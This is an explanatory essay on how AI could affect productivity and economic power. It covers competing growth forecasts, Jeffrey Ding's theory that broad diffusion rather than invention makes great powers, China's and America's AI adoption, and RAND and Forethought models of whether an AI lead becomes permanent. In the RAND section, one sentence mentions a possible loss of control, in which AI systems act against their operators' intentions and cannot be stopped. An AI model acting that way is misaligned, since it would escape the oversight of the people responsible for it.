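Forecasters using the same kind of task accounting have reached very different answers. Haskel and Corrado cite estimates of AI's effect on labour productivity (output per hour of work) ranging from 0.12 to 3.5 percentage points a year. In 2024, economists at the OECD expected AI to add 0.25 to 0.6 points a year to total factor productivity growth in the United States. They have since raised that estimate to up to 0.9 points, after modelling 65 industries separately (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*).

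The table adds forecasts from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the bank Goldman Sachs and Epoch AI, all taken from Cunningham's review. The forecasts measure different things, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Forecast | Result | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.07 points a year, total factor productivity, US | AI affects 4.6% of tasks in ten years |
| IMF, 2025 | 0.2 points a year, productivity, Europe | Acemoglu's method over five years, with European data |
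| Aghion and Bunel, from tasks | 0.68 points a year, total factor productivity | AI affects 30% of tasks in ten years |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2026 | Up to 0.9 points a year, total factor productivity, US | Large gains in knowledge-based services, small ones in manual work |
| Aghion and Bunel, from history | 0.8 to 1.3 points a year, productivity | AI has the effect of computers or of electricity |
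| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Just under 1.5 points a year, labour productivity, US | Most businesses adopt AI, which could replace up to a quarter of current work |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme scenario | GDP growth of 15% a year by 2030, US | AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Growth of 30% a year by 2035, world | Enough compute to automate most tasks within two decades |

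These forecasts differ over how much of the economy's work AI takes over, and how soon. As long as people still have to do an important part of the work, that part limits total output. Suppose AI makes 30 per cent of all work free. If the economy needs every task in fixed proportions, its costs fall from 100 to 70, so the same resources produce 43 per cent more. If it can shift partly from expensive tasks to cheap ones, as much as Korinek and colleagues assume, output roughly doubles. In both cases the gain comes once, and growth then slows unless AI takes over more tasks.

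If AI could do everything, that limit would disappear. Today, 10 per cent more capital raises output by only about 3 per cent, because there are no more workers to go with it. If machines could also do the workers' jobs, 10 per cent more machines would produce about 10 per cent more output, some of which could pay for still more machines. The economist Robin Hanson used this reasoning in a 2001 paper to arrive at growth of 45 per cent a year. The scenario from Korinek and colleagues shows that growth can exceed 10 per cent without complete automation, at least for a few years, but only if AI takes over tasks very quickly. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), AI is used in 4 per cent of all tasks in 2030 in the group's modest scenario, 12 per cent in the substantial one and nearly a third in the extreme one. GDP is then 1.6, 8.3 or 32 per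 cent higher than it would be without AI.

Korinek and colleagues, who published through Anthropic's research institute, attach no probabilities to these scenarios. Epoch AI's lead author has said he does not personally expect 30 per cent growth in the United States over the next ten years. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, forecasters with good records and the general public. The median answer in every group was US growth of 2.5 per cent a year, half a point above the usual medium-term forecast. The same people expected large advances in AI by 2030, so most of them evidently believe that capable AI will take a long time to change the economy.

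### What the productivity figures show

US labour productivity has been growing faster than it did in the 2010s. Syverson (2026), an economist at the University of Chicago, puts growth at about 2.2 per cent a year since mid-2022, up from 1.5 per cent. If that continued for ten years, GDP per head would be 7 per cent higher than at the old rate. The current growth rate is still below the nearly 3 per cent a year seen between 1995 and 2004.

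The most recent figures are higher, but quarterly data are unreliable. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the first estimate, reported in Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). In December, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised the estimate to 4.9 per cent. That revision of 1.3 points is nearly twice the 0.7-point improvement that economists are trying to explain. Over the year to that quarter, productivity grew by 2.4 per cent, though it fell slightly in manufacturing.

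China's statistics office publishes output per worker only once a year, not quarterly, and the figure for 2026 is not yet out. Officially, the economy grew by about 5 per cent in 2025 while the workforce shrank slightly, so output per worker rose by a little over 5 per cent. That is about twice the American rate, but it is weak evidence of AI's effect, since China is still adding capital quickly and moving people from farms into more productive jobs.

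Economists disagree about how much of the improvement in American productivity comes from AI. The timing suggests that AI didn't start it, because productivity picked up in 2022, when investment in AI was small and few firms used it. Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on the total has been small so far. Other research from the Federal Reserve attributes much of the improvement to investment and to heavier use of equipment and labour, according to International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026).

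The evidence from individual industries is more favourable. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) reports that since generative AI appeared, productivity has grown much faster in the information sector, one of the heaviest users of AI, than in the economy as a whole. Syverson found that productivity had improved more in industries that used more AI, though the link was weak enough to be chance. The link was more than twice as strong without retail, where productivity had improved a great deal with little AI, but he warned against simply dropping an inconvenient industry. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Cakir Melek and Miller, 2026) also found faster productivity growth in industries with more AI, but adoption explained little of the overall improvement, most of which came from a few industries. However, the economist Alex Imas, in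 *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, changed his mind in March 2026 after a large upward revision of the national figures, which he took as a sign that AI was beginning to have an effect.

Managers may overestimate how much AI has helped their companies so far. US executives surveyed for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI had made their firms more productive, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived. The gains seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand rather than cost cutting. The task-based formula counts only cost savings, so it would miss much of this benefit.

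Early figures may also understate the benefit. When a company pays employees to redesign its work around AI, accountants record their wages as a cost. If the same employees had built an office, it would count as output. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms reorganise and too high later, when they benefit from the changes. Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, and Syverson's earlier research suggests that the low phase can last more than a decade. The theory is plausible, but it makes current figures hard to interpret, because weak growth now is consistent with either a later boom or none.

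### Who captures the profits

A leader's extra income comes largely from foreign customers. Only 19 per cent of traffic to ChatGPT comes from the United States, according to the Council of Economic Advisers, although many of the foreign users pay nothing. If, for illustration, foreign customers paid American companies $200 billion a year for AI and 30 per cent of that were profit, the companies' owners would gain $60 billion, or about 0.2 per cent of US output of roughly $30 trillion. The customers would keep whatever the AI was worth to them beyond its price.

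Competition makes it difficult to charge foreigners much more, because a company that could switch to a free model slightly behind the frontier will pay only for the difference in quality. Carollo and colleagues cite surveys in which fewer than 6 per cent of American consumers who use AI use open-source models, many of which are Chinese. But such models have recently gained a large share on services that direct each request to a cheap supplier. These services' customers are mostly sophisticated heavy users, whose choices may be an early sign of what others will do.

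Some of the profit also goes to suppliers in other countries. The rush to build data centres has pushed up the price of memory chips, most of which come from South Korean companies. TSMC earns money whether an American or a Chinese model runs on the chips it makes.

Ownership would matter more if AI replaced workers on a large scale. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent by 2030, because much of the gain goes to the owners of capital. A country could then use AI everywhere while a good part of the income went to foreign shareholders. In standard models, investors eventually build enough new capital to bring returns back to normal, and the gain goes to wages. Labour's share of US output, as measured by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, fell to 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947.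 That fits the theory, but many other things affect the share.

Controlling supply adds little to the leader's own output, but it is valuable because the leader can withhold something a rival needs. This power is limited with models, because a country that loses access to a closed model can run an open-weight one that is a few months behind. It is greater with advanced chips, which are much harder to replace.

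### The White House and the second "Great Divergence"

In a January 2026 paper, the Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI could cause a second "Great Divergence", the term historians use for the period after the Industrial Revolution when industrial countries pulled away from the rest of the world. The council points to the American lead in investment and compute, and expects AI to transform the US economy. The White House repeated this prediction in April in *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

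The council's case for large gains rests partly on a weak argument. It calculates that AI-related investment raised GDP at an annual rate of 1.3 per cent in the first half of 2025, and says this seems to rule out the lowest forecasts. But those forecasts are about how much AI adds to productivity, while the 1.3 per cent is money spent on building. A data centre counts towards GDP in the year it is built, even if it is never used. The council says in a footnote that the figure excludes any productivity gains.

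Large gains would cause a divergence only if they stayed mostly in the leading countries, and the council's own evidence suggests they would not. The council calls the gap between the best models of each country relatively small, and cites a Microsoft estimate that Israel, the furthest behind of the seven countries with a model among the top 200, was only 11 months behind the United States. Israel and Singapore use Anthropic's Claude more per head than the United States does, and middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024. Low-income countries accounted for less than 1 per cent, partly for lack of electricity. If AI does cause a divergence, low-income countries are more likely than China to be left behind.

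Forecasts for individual countries support that reading. The IMF expects AI to raise productivity in Luxembourg by 2 per cent over five years, more than four times as much as in Romania. Luxembourg has no frontier model, but it has many banks and other offices where AI is useful. The OECD expects Britain and the United States to be among the countries that gain most, with gains up to 50 per cent smaller in several other large economies because of their mix of industries and slower adoption. In both forecasts, a country's gain depends on the work its people do and how quickly its firms adopt AI, and hardly at all on who trains the models.

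The council also leaves out AI that can do everything a person can, which it says would lead to "absolutely explosive growth". Leading would matter most in that scenario.

### What a constant lag costs

Suppose that a follower's AI is always eight months behind, near the upper end of the 2026 estimates, and that AI adds the same amount to growth in both countries once they have it. For the first eight months only the leader benefits. After that both grow at the same rate, and the follower's output stays at the level the leader reached eight months earlier. If AI adds a fraction g to growth each year and the lag is L years, then

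follower's output ÷ leader's output = 1 / (1 + g)^L

An eight-month lead is two-thirds of a year. If AI adds 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth, about what Goldman Sachs expected, the follower's output is about 1 per cent lower than the leader's (a ratio of 0.990). If AI adds 20 points, the follower's output is about 11 per cent lower (a ratio of 0.886), which puts the leader about 13 per cent ahead.

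The gap does not widen in percentage terms in either case. After five years at 20 points, AI has multiplied the leader's output by 2.49 and the follower's by 2.20. After ten years the figures are 6.19 and 5.48, and the ratio is the same. The gap in dollars does grow, because both economies are larger, and a leader 13 per cent ahead could outspend its rival on weapons by a sizeable amount. One per cent of US output today is about $300 billion a year, roughly what private investors put into American AI in 2025.

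Work by the economists Jones and Tonetti helps explain why a late start need not do lasting damage. Firms tend to automate a task when a machine costs about the same as a person, so they gain little at first. The gain grows afterwards because machines improve faster than people, by at least 3 percentage points a year in the industries the economists studied. A firm that switches later buys a machine that already includes the improvements it missed.

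Slow adoption of AI can easily reduce a country's output more than an eight-month lag in models. With gains from AI of 1.5 points a year, a country whose firms adopt it three years late has about 4 per cent less output, four times the loss from the lag. Better use can also make up for worse models. If the follower's firms gained 2 points a year from AI while the leader's gained 1.5, the follower would catch up in less than three years and then move ahead.

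The result depends on a steady rate of growth. If AI's contribution rose from 1.5 to 20 percentage points a year while the lag stayed at eight months, the leader's advantage would grow from about 1 to 13 per cent. It would grow further if the leader could use its extra output to lengthen the lag, as theories of self-reinforcing growth predict.

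## What earlier technological revolutions show about leaders and followers

Economic history gives some support to the idea that slow adoption harms a country more than a short lag in the technology itself. Scholars of great powers have usually started instead from leading-sector theory, according to which power goes to the state that dominates innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries. *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, a Foundation for American Innovation review, quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner, who described the winning position as a "near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

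Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that power goes to the state that spreads a general-purpose technology through its whole economy, whoever invented it. He makes this argument in his doctoral thesis, *The Rise and Fall of Great Technologies and Powers* (Ding, 2021), and in the 2024 book it became, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*.

Arithmetic shows why that is plausible. If a new industry makes up 5 per cent of the economy and doubles its productivity, national output rises by about 5 per cent. A technology that raises productivity by only 10 per cent, but in industries that make up 80 per cent of the economy, adds 8 per cent. Leading-sector theorists can reply that the new industry also earns monopoly profits abroad and passes its methods on to other industries, so arithmetic alone can't settle the dispute. Ding therefore looks for points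 where the theories' predictions differ.

| | Leading-sector theory | Diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the gains arrive | Soon after the breakthrough | Decades later |
| Source of the advantage | Monopoly profits in a new industry | Faster adoption than rivals |
| Where productivity rises | Mainly in a few industries | Across many industries |
| Institutions that help | Those that produce top scientists and leading firms | Those that train many ordinary engineers |

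### Britain and iron machines

British cotton production surged after the invention of the spinning jenny and the water frame, two machines for making thread. But textiles accounted for only a small part of the later growth in productivity, industrial production and GDP per head, as Wellisz (2024) notes in *Tomorrow's Electricity*. This fits poorly with leading-sector theory, which predicts that profits from cotton would have quickly put Britain ahead of France and the Netherlands.

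Ding attributes Britain's rise to a slower process, in which one trade after another adopted iron machinery and factory methods over several decades. British industry did this on a larger scale than its rivals. In ChinaTalk's interview *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding emphasises iron, metalworking and mechanisation in general, though some accounts of the book focus on James Watt's steam engine.

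France had the best elite engineering schools, such as the École Polytechnique, but Britain had a higher average level of technical skill among the mechanics and machinists who installed the machines and kept them running. Many of them learned from evening lectures at mechanics' institutes, as Ding recalls in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of four reviews with his reply. Gao (2025), in another review of Ding's book, thinks Ding should have said more about artisan networks and informal apprenticeships, which made up for Britain's weak higher education. If Gao is right, a good part of Britain's advantage came from informal arrangements that a government could not easily copy.

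### America, Germany and interchangeable parts

The United States took over from Britain as the leading economy, becoming both the world's largest and more productive than Britain's. Leading-sector theory implies that Germany should have done so, because it had the world's leading chemical industry and many of the best scientists between 1870 and 1914.

Ding's explanation is the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts. When a factory makes each copy of a part to the same measurements, workers can assemble a product without filing pieces to fit, and repairers can replace a broken part from stock. American manufacturers used the method for sewing machines, bicycles and many other goods. Universities helped by teaching mechanical engineering as a practical subject. The land-grant universities, which the federal government had endowed with public land, extended this teaching beyond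 a few elite institutions to the whole country.

Electricity, the most famous technology of the period, spread too late to explain much of this. Wellisz dates the electrical generator to 1871, but most industry did not electrify for decades. A typical factory had one steam engine that drove all the machines through shafts and belts. Replacing that engine with a large electric motor brought the owner little benefit. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

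The contrast with Germany is less sharp than it looks, because German GDP per head grew almost as fast as American. The economist Angus Maddison estimates that American GDP per head rose from 77 per cent of the British level in 1870 to 108 per cent in 1913, while Germany's rose from 58 to 74 per cent. Annual growth was about 1.8 per cent in the United States, 1.6 in Germany and 1.0 in Britain. Germany did not take the lead partly because it started poorer. The case shows that dominance in chemicals was not enough to put Germany first, but it does not show that Germany gained little from it.

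### Japan and the computer

Japan in the 1980s is the best test of the two theories, because leading-sector theory clearly predicts that Japan would overtake the United States, and it did not. Japanese firms had taken much of the world market in consumer electronics and in important semiconductor components. Henry Kissinger warned in the Washington Post that this strength would eventually become military power, and a poll in the late 1980s found Americans more worried about Japan than about the Soviet Union. Japan's total factor productivity reached about 90 per cent of the American level, then stalled in the 1990s.

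Ding points to the use of computers, which American firms adopted faster and in more industries than Japanese firms did. The gap widened during the 1990s. In his review, the historian Victor Seow sums up Ding's account as saying that computerisation did not change Japan's service industries enough. Japan had built centres of excellence at certain universities but trained too few software engineers elsewhere. American universities were more decentralised and set up computer science courses more quickly, and the United States also drew in foreign students and engineers.

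But Ding himself also lists fiscal and monetary policy among the causes of Japan's stall. David Kang, another reviewer, blames a long refusal to reform the economy, which grew by less than 1 per cent a year between 1990 and 2019. Kang also argues that Japan could never have matched the United States because its population was too small. Ding replies that Japan's total GDP reached 71 per cent of America's in the early 1990s. China's is about 65 per cent today. The case is strong evidence against the belief that leading industries are enough, but it doesn't show how much of the stall came from slow computerisation.

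The Soviet Union had a similar weakness. It had more scientists with doctorates than the United States and launched Sputnik, but its planned economy spread new methods poorly between factories. Ding cites a 1969 CIA report that found the Soviet system lacked the fast, almost biological spread of new ideas that a market economy has.

### A test with more countries

Ding also tested statistically whether training engineers helps a technology spread in countries that are not great powers. He estimated how widely universities taught software engineering in 19 advanced and emerging economies from 1995 to 2020. Computers spread further where the teaching was broader, and the result held when he changed the statistical model.

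The test found that broad training went together with wider use of computers, but it does not show that wider use made a country more powerful. Ding still relies on the historical cases for that claim. The test also cannot fully rule out the reverse explanation, that countries with many computers open more computer science departments because employers ask for programmers. It covers only one general-purpose technology.

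### Objections to the theory

Ding's theory rests on only three industrial revolutions, and he knew how each had ended before he decided which technology mattered. Drezner complains in his review that the theory is useful only in retrospect, since nobody can be sure in advance which technology will turn out to be general-purpose. Ding answers that there are ways to estimate this. The economist Sergio Petralia, for example, counts how many classes of patent use the vocabulary of a given technology. The objection matters much less for AI, since firms in nearly every industry already use it. The same problem is harder to answer for institutions, because almost any successful country can seem to have had the right schools if the theory doesn't specify which kinds of training work. Two other reviewers, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, point out that Ding does not specify this, and he concedes the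 point.

Nations also rise for reasons that have little to do with technology, including war, population, trade and the decisions of their rivals. Ding accepts this. He told a podcast by ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that he asks only how technology drove Britain's rise, if it did. Ding (2023) also cautioned the US Senate that his findings, which concern economic power, had less bearing on other ways AI could affect national security. A government that fears a rival's ability to break into its networks can accept Ding's account of iron and computers and still want the best AI model.

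The past may also be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread. Ding estimates that earlier revolutions took four or five decades to spread through society, because people had to rebuild factories and create new branches of engineering. Anyone with an internet connection can use a chatbot on the day it comes out. An early measurement suggested that this made less difference than one might expect. The economist David Deming told The Harvard Crimson (2024) that early adoption of generative AI was on the same scale as that of personal computers and the internet. However, the models of that time mostly answered questions.

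Wei and Solingen raise a more serious possibility, that AI could replace workers so quickly that it drives its own spread. Ding's account depends on a shortage of people who can fit a new technology to a particular business. AI agents already do a large part of that work, writing software and connecting it to a company's existing systems. If they can do the rest as well, a country with few ordinary engineers would no longer be at much of a disadvantage, and the quality and supply of AI would matter more than Ding expects. Agents would take much longer to overcome non-technical obstacles, such as regulators, unions and managers who do not want to reorganise. Some economists go further and argue that AI could break the historical pattern by speeding up its own improvement.

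### China's record of spreading technology

In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding argues that China is better at inventing technology than at spreading it. His evidence comes mostly from earlier digital technologies. China ranked 83rd in an index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places below the United States. In 2018, American firms had an average cloud adoption rate of more than 85 per cent, over twice the Chinese rate. Cloud adoption matters for AI because most companies use AI through the cloud. By 2020, fewer than a tenth of small and medium-sized Chinese firms had begun to use data-based predictions.

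He gives several reasons. Large state-owned companies hesitated to put their data on other firms' servers, and censorship and rules on storing data in China made foreign cloud services difficult for small businesses to use. China also had fewer than half as many AI practitioners as the United States, and a government ministry estimated the shortage at 5 million people. Many Chinese universities that offered a degree in AI lacked the computers and data to give students any practice.

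Most of these figures date from between 2013 and 2023, before China had good models. The index ranking is also unfair to China, because access per person mainly reflects income, and China is a middle-income country with a large rural population. Ding admits that adoption was also slow outside China. In an April 2024 survey, just 7 per cent of Americans said they used ChatGPT every day.

China's longer record is better than the index suggests. Kang notes that, according to Ding's own book, 78 per cent of China's growth between 1978 and 2007 came from higher total factor productivity. China started so far behind that it could hardly have achieved this without adopting a great deal of foreign technology. But growth in total factor productivity fell from 2.8 per cent a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis to 0.7 per cent in the decade after it. It is easier to copy methods that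 already work elsewhere than to find uses for a technology that is new to everyone.

China may also be training more ordinary technicians than Ding thinks. Gao, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says a vocational certificate programme taught AI-related skills to more than 4 million technicians between 2019 and 2023. In Ding's theory, such technicians matter more than star researchers, although a short certificate may teach them very little. Ding still thinks the United States is better placed to spread AI, but warns that it would harm itself by turning away Chinese students, who add to its supply of engineers.

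Open-weight models could remove one of the obstacles Ding lists, since a state-owned company can run them on its own machines and keep its data there. In Sinica Podcast's *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, the host asked Ding whether open source and strong technology companies were finally closing the gap.

### "AI Plus" and adoption today

China's leaders have made diffusion an official goal. In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" plan (translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). Its targets are for new-generation smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate of over 70 per cent by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030. In January 2026 eight government departments followed it with a plan for manufacturing (Ma, 2026, *China sets 2027 goal for breakthrough in core AI tech*). That plan also aims to secure China's supply of core AI technologies,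 so Beijing has not given up on leading sectors.

China's new Five-Year Plan covers cloud computing, which Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), attributes to American chip controls. China has too few advanced chips, so it has to get more work out of those it has, and one way is to move more companies onto shared cloud services. If that succeeds, the controls will have helped China correct the weakness that Ding identified.

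Progress towards the 70 per cent target is hard to judge because it depends heavily on what counts as use. If owning a phone with a built-in AI assistant is enough, China could meet the target as people replace their old phones, without any company changing how it works. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, counted 602 million users of generative AI at the end of 2025, which is 43 per cent of the population and more than double the number a year earlier.

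A quarter of US businesses use AI, up from about 18 per cent at the end of 2025, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms the share is over 60 per cent. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53 per cent of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it every day. The 53 per cent figure is higher than the Census Bureau's partly because Gallup counts employees who use AI occasionally, perhaps without their employer's knowledge, while the Census Bureau surveys businesses.

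Nobody can yet say with confidence whether Chinese or American firms use AI more, because few Chinese figures match either survey. The count of 602 million includes students and people who use a chatbot for fun, so China's 43 per cent is not comparable with America's 25 per cent.

Factories are the exception to China's slow adoption of new technologies. The International Federation of Robotics counted 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024, 54 per cent of the world's new robots, and about 34,000 in the United States. Ding's essay, which lists industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese businesses were slow to adopt, is out of date on this point. Most of these robots repeat fixed movements and contain little AI, but a factory that already has robots, sensors and people to maintain them can add AI more cheaply than one without them. Manufacturing is also about a quarter of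 China's economy, compared with a tenth of America's.

Like China today, Japan excelled at manufacturing in the 1980s, but it fell behind because its service industries gained too little from computers. Services now make up more than half of China's output. The better test of Ding's claim will therefore be whether Chinese banks, hospitals, shops and offices adopt AI as readily as factories have adopted robots, rather than the number of robots or the release date of the next frontier model.

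## Testing whether a temporary lead can become permanent

A few months' lead in AI would matter far more if it helped the leader get further ahead. That could happen if the leader's AI speeds up AI research, or if its income from AI buys more chips than the follower can afford. Sytsma (2026) modelled both effects for RAND in *Decisive Economic Advantage*.

Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that economic feedback keeps widening until the follower can no longer restore the balance without a large outside shock. The term echoes philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough for complete world domination. Sytsma's term concerns only resources, so a country could have such an advantage and never use it against anyone.

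### The RAND model

The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, which can be countries or blocs. Both use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any job a person can. Output per person is

y = k^α × [X × (1 + ηa)]^(1−α)

where k is capital per person, X is the quality of technology, a is the number of AI agents per person and η is the number of people each agent can replace. Capital's share of income, α, is 0.3. This is the usual production formula with AI agents counted as extra workers.

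Sytsma then takes logarithms and follows the gaps between the two economies in technology (T), deployment of AI (D), hardware (H) and capital (K). The income gap is

Y = αK + (1−α)(T + D)

A gap of 0 is parity, 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much. With simpler letters than Sytsma's, the gaps change over time like this:

dT/dt = φ + λ₁T + β × min(D, H)

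dD/dt = ξ + λ₂D + ρT − τ × max(D − H, 0)

dH/dt = ψ + λ₃H + μY

The technology gap grows with use, because a country learns from the AI it runs. Its hardware limits how much AI it can run, so the equation takes the smaller of D and H. Better technology encourages wider deployment until hardware runs short, and a richer country can buy more hardware.

| Letter | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
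|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Head start in technology, deployment and hardware, which fades after 3 to 24 months | 0 to 1 |
| λ₁ | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λ₂ | Effect of the deployment gap on its own growth | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ₃ | Effect of the hardware gap on its own growth | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | Learning from use | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | Effect of better technology on deployment | 0 to 1 |
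| μ | Effect of higher income on hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | Strength of the brake when hardware runs short | 0.1 to 0.9 |

A negative λ means the gap tends to close, because the follower copies and invests. At −0.14, half the gap closes in five years if nothing else affects it. A positive λ₁ means the leader's better AI helps it pull further ahead, which is the idea behind an "intelligence explosion".

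Investors can respond to differences in productivity at once or slowly. Suppose the technology gap is 0.5 and the deployment gap is 0.2. If investors respond at once, the leader's income is twice the follower's. If they respond slowly, it is 1.6 times the follower's at first and approaches double as investment catches up.

### When a gap grows and when it closes

After the head start fades, the outcome depends on whether the forces that widen the gaps are stronger than those that close them. Sytsma works out the answer for four cases.

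| | Enough hardware | Hardware shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Fast capital | The gap grows if λ₁ + λ₂ > 0 or βρ > λ₁λ₂ | The gap grows if λ₁ + λ₃ + μ > 0 or βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ) |
| Slow capital | Same condition, but the income gap takes longer to appear | The gap grows if βμ > λ₁(λ₃ + μ), or if delayed investment upsets the balance in other ways |

If λ₁ and λ₂ are both negative, their product measures how quickly the follower catches up. βρ measures how strongly use and technology improve each other. A lead can therefore grow even when knowledge leaks to the follower, as long as the leader learns from its customers faster than the follower learns from the leader. If hardware is short, use can't grow until more chips are added, so the speed at which income turns into hardware (μ) replaces ρ.

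In one of Sytsma's examples, whether the gap grows or closes depends on hardware. All three λ values are −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With enough hardware, βρ is 0.08 and λ₁λ₂ is 0.0225, so the gap grows. With a shortage, βμ is 0.01 and λ₁(λ₃ + μ) is 0.015, so the gap closes, though the equations imply that it would take about 32 years to halve.

### Most of the result comes from one range

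Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing every value at random from its range. The gap closed in 21 per cent of them. In another 28 per cent it grew slowly, leaving the leader about 30 per cent richer on average after 20 years. In the remaining 51 per cent the leader became at least a hundred times as rich as the follower, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower.

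A longer head start made the final gap larger but hardly changed how often the gap closed. With fast capital, 46 per cent of runs reached the hundredfold gap after a three-month head start and 62 per cent after a two-year one. The follower caught up in about 20 per cent of runs, however long the head start. In this model, whether a lead lasts depends much more on the strength of the feedback than on the length of the lead.

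These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. λ₁ is equally likely to take any value from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62 per cent of the runs assume from the start that AI progress reinforces itself. All of those runs diverge, and they account for 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached the hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 runs without self-reinforcing progress, only 82, or about 5 per cent, reached it.

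The upper limit of 0.50 is itself a rough estimate. Sytsma starts from software progress that doubles every six months, a rate of about 1.4 a year, and supposes that automated research makes it four times as fast. Half of the extra progress counts towards productivity, and a quarter of that stays out of the follower's reach, so

λ₁ = 1.4 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.53

which Sytsma rounds down. If followers absorbed 95 per cent of the speed-up instead of 75, the limit would be about 0.1. Sytsma tested other choices and found that they mattered little. Cutting capital's share of income to 0.1, for example, changed the proportion of diverging runs by less than a percentage point. Everything therefore depends on whether AI progress reinforces itself and how much of it a rival can copy.

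### How a late response fares

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower acts only when the leader is already five times as rich. One policy, "full-stack denial", slows the leader's research and its purchases of hardware. Another, "ecosystem containment", limits how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI. The table shows how often each policy kept the gap below a hundredfold in runs where it would otherwise have reached that level.

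| Policy | Self-reinforcing AI progress | No self-reinforcing progress |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, strong | 1% | 19% |

In runs where progress reinforces itself, strong denial works about 25 per cent of the time if the follower acts early, but only 12 per cent if it waits until the leader is five times as rich, and the chance keeps falling after that. Even when the policy fails, it delays the hundredfold gap, though only by about a year. The leader takes ten years on average to reach that gap in these runs and longer in the others, which leaves more time to respond.

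Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This conclusion is less clear when progress does not reinforce itself, because strong denial then works about equally well over a range of early starting points. The results in the self-reinforcing runs are also poor partly because the policies are small. Strong denial lowers λ₁ by only 0.06, so a value of 0.30 falls to 0.24 and the gap keeps growing.

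A follower may have nothing it can withhold from the leader. The United States can withhold chips from China because US allies control much of the supply. If China were the follower, it would have to withhold something American companies need from it, such as critical minerals.

### What the model leaves out

The most important simplification is the assumption that AI can replace people in every job. In an appendix, Sytsma finds that a decisive advantage is possible even if AI replaces people only partly. Whether the income gap is then larger or smaller depends on how much AI each side already uses.

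The model also assumes that AI always does what its operators want. Sytsma excludes accidents, misuse and loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot stop them. A country that gained a hundredfold lead by deploying AI as fast as possible might lose that lead, and much else, if it could not control the AI.

Several other omissions probably make leads look more durable than they are. The model has no trade in goods or services, and the follower doesn't copy any harder as it falls further behind. Sytsma acknowledges that if catch-up grew stronger as the gap widened, the lead could become very large but stop short of growing forever. Because the model has only one kind of hardware, it also leaves out the power of a company such as ASML, which could sell its machines to either side.

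Sytsma's two economies start level, unlike those of the United States and China. American output per person is already about six times China's at market exchange rates, but China is still a serious rival because it has four times as many people. Sytsma measures gaps per person, so a hundredfold gap would make the American economy about 25 times the size of China's.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

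Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) raises a similar possibility using a much simpler model. It starts from the feedback loop in Robin Hanson's 2001 paper, in which machines do all the work and their output pays for more machines. Davidson argues that growth would then speed up as an economy got larger, though he notes that most economists do not expect this.

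Suppose that each country's output Y grows according to

dY/dt = aY²

The growth rate is then aY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Starting from Y₀, output after t years is

Y = Y₀ / (1 − aY₀t)

In this example, the leader starts at 2 and grows at 10 per cent a year, so a is 0.05. The follower starts at 1 and grows at 5 per cent a year.

| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's output | Follower's growth rate | Ratio |
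|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 10% | 1.00 | 5.0% | 2 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 20% | 1.33 | 6.7% | 3 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 50% | 1.67 | 8.3% | 6 |
| 9 | 20.0 | 100% | 1.82 | 9.1% | 11 |

If both economies instead grew by 10 per cent a year, the ratio would still be 2. The formula makes the leader's output infinite in year ten, which is impossible, so a shortage of energy, materials or something else would have to slow growth before then.

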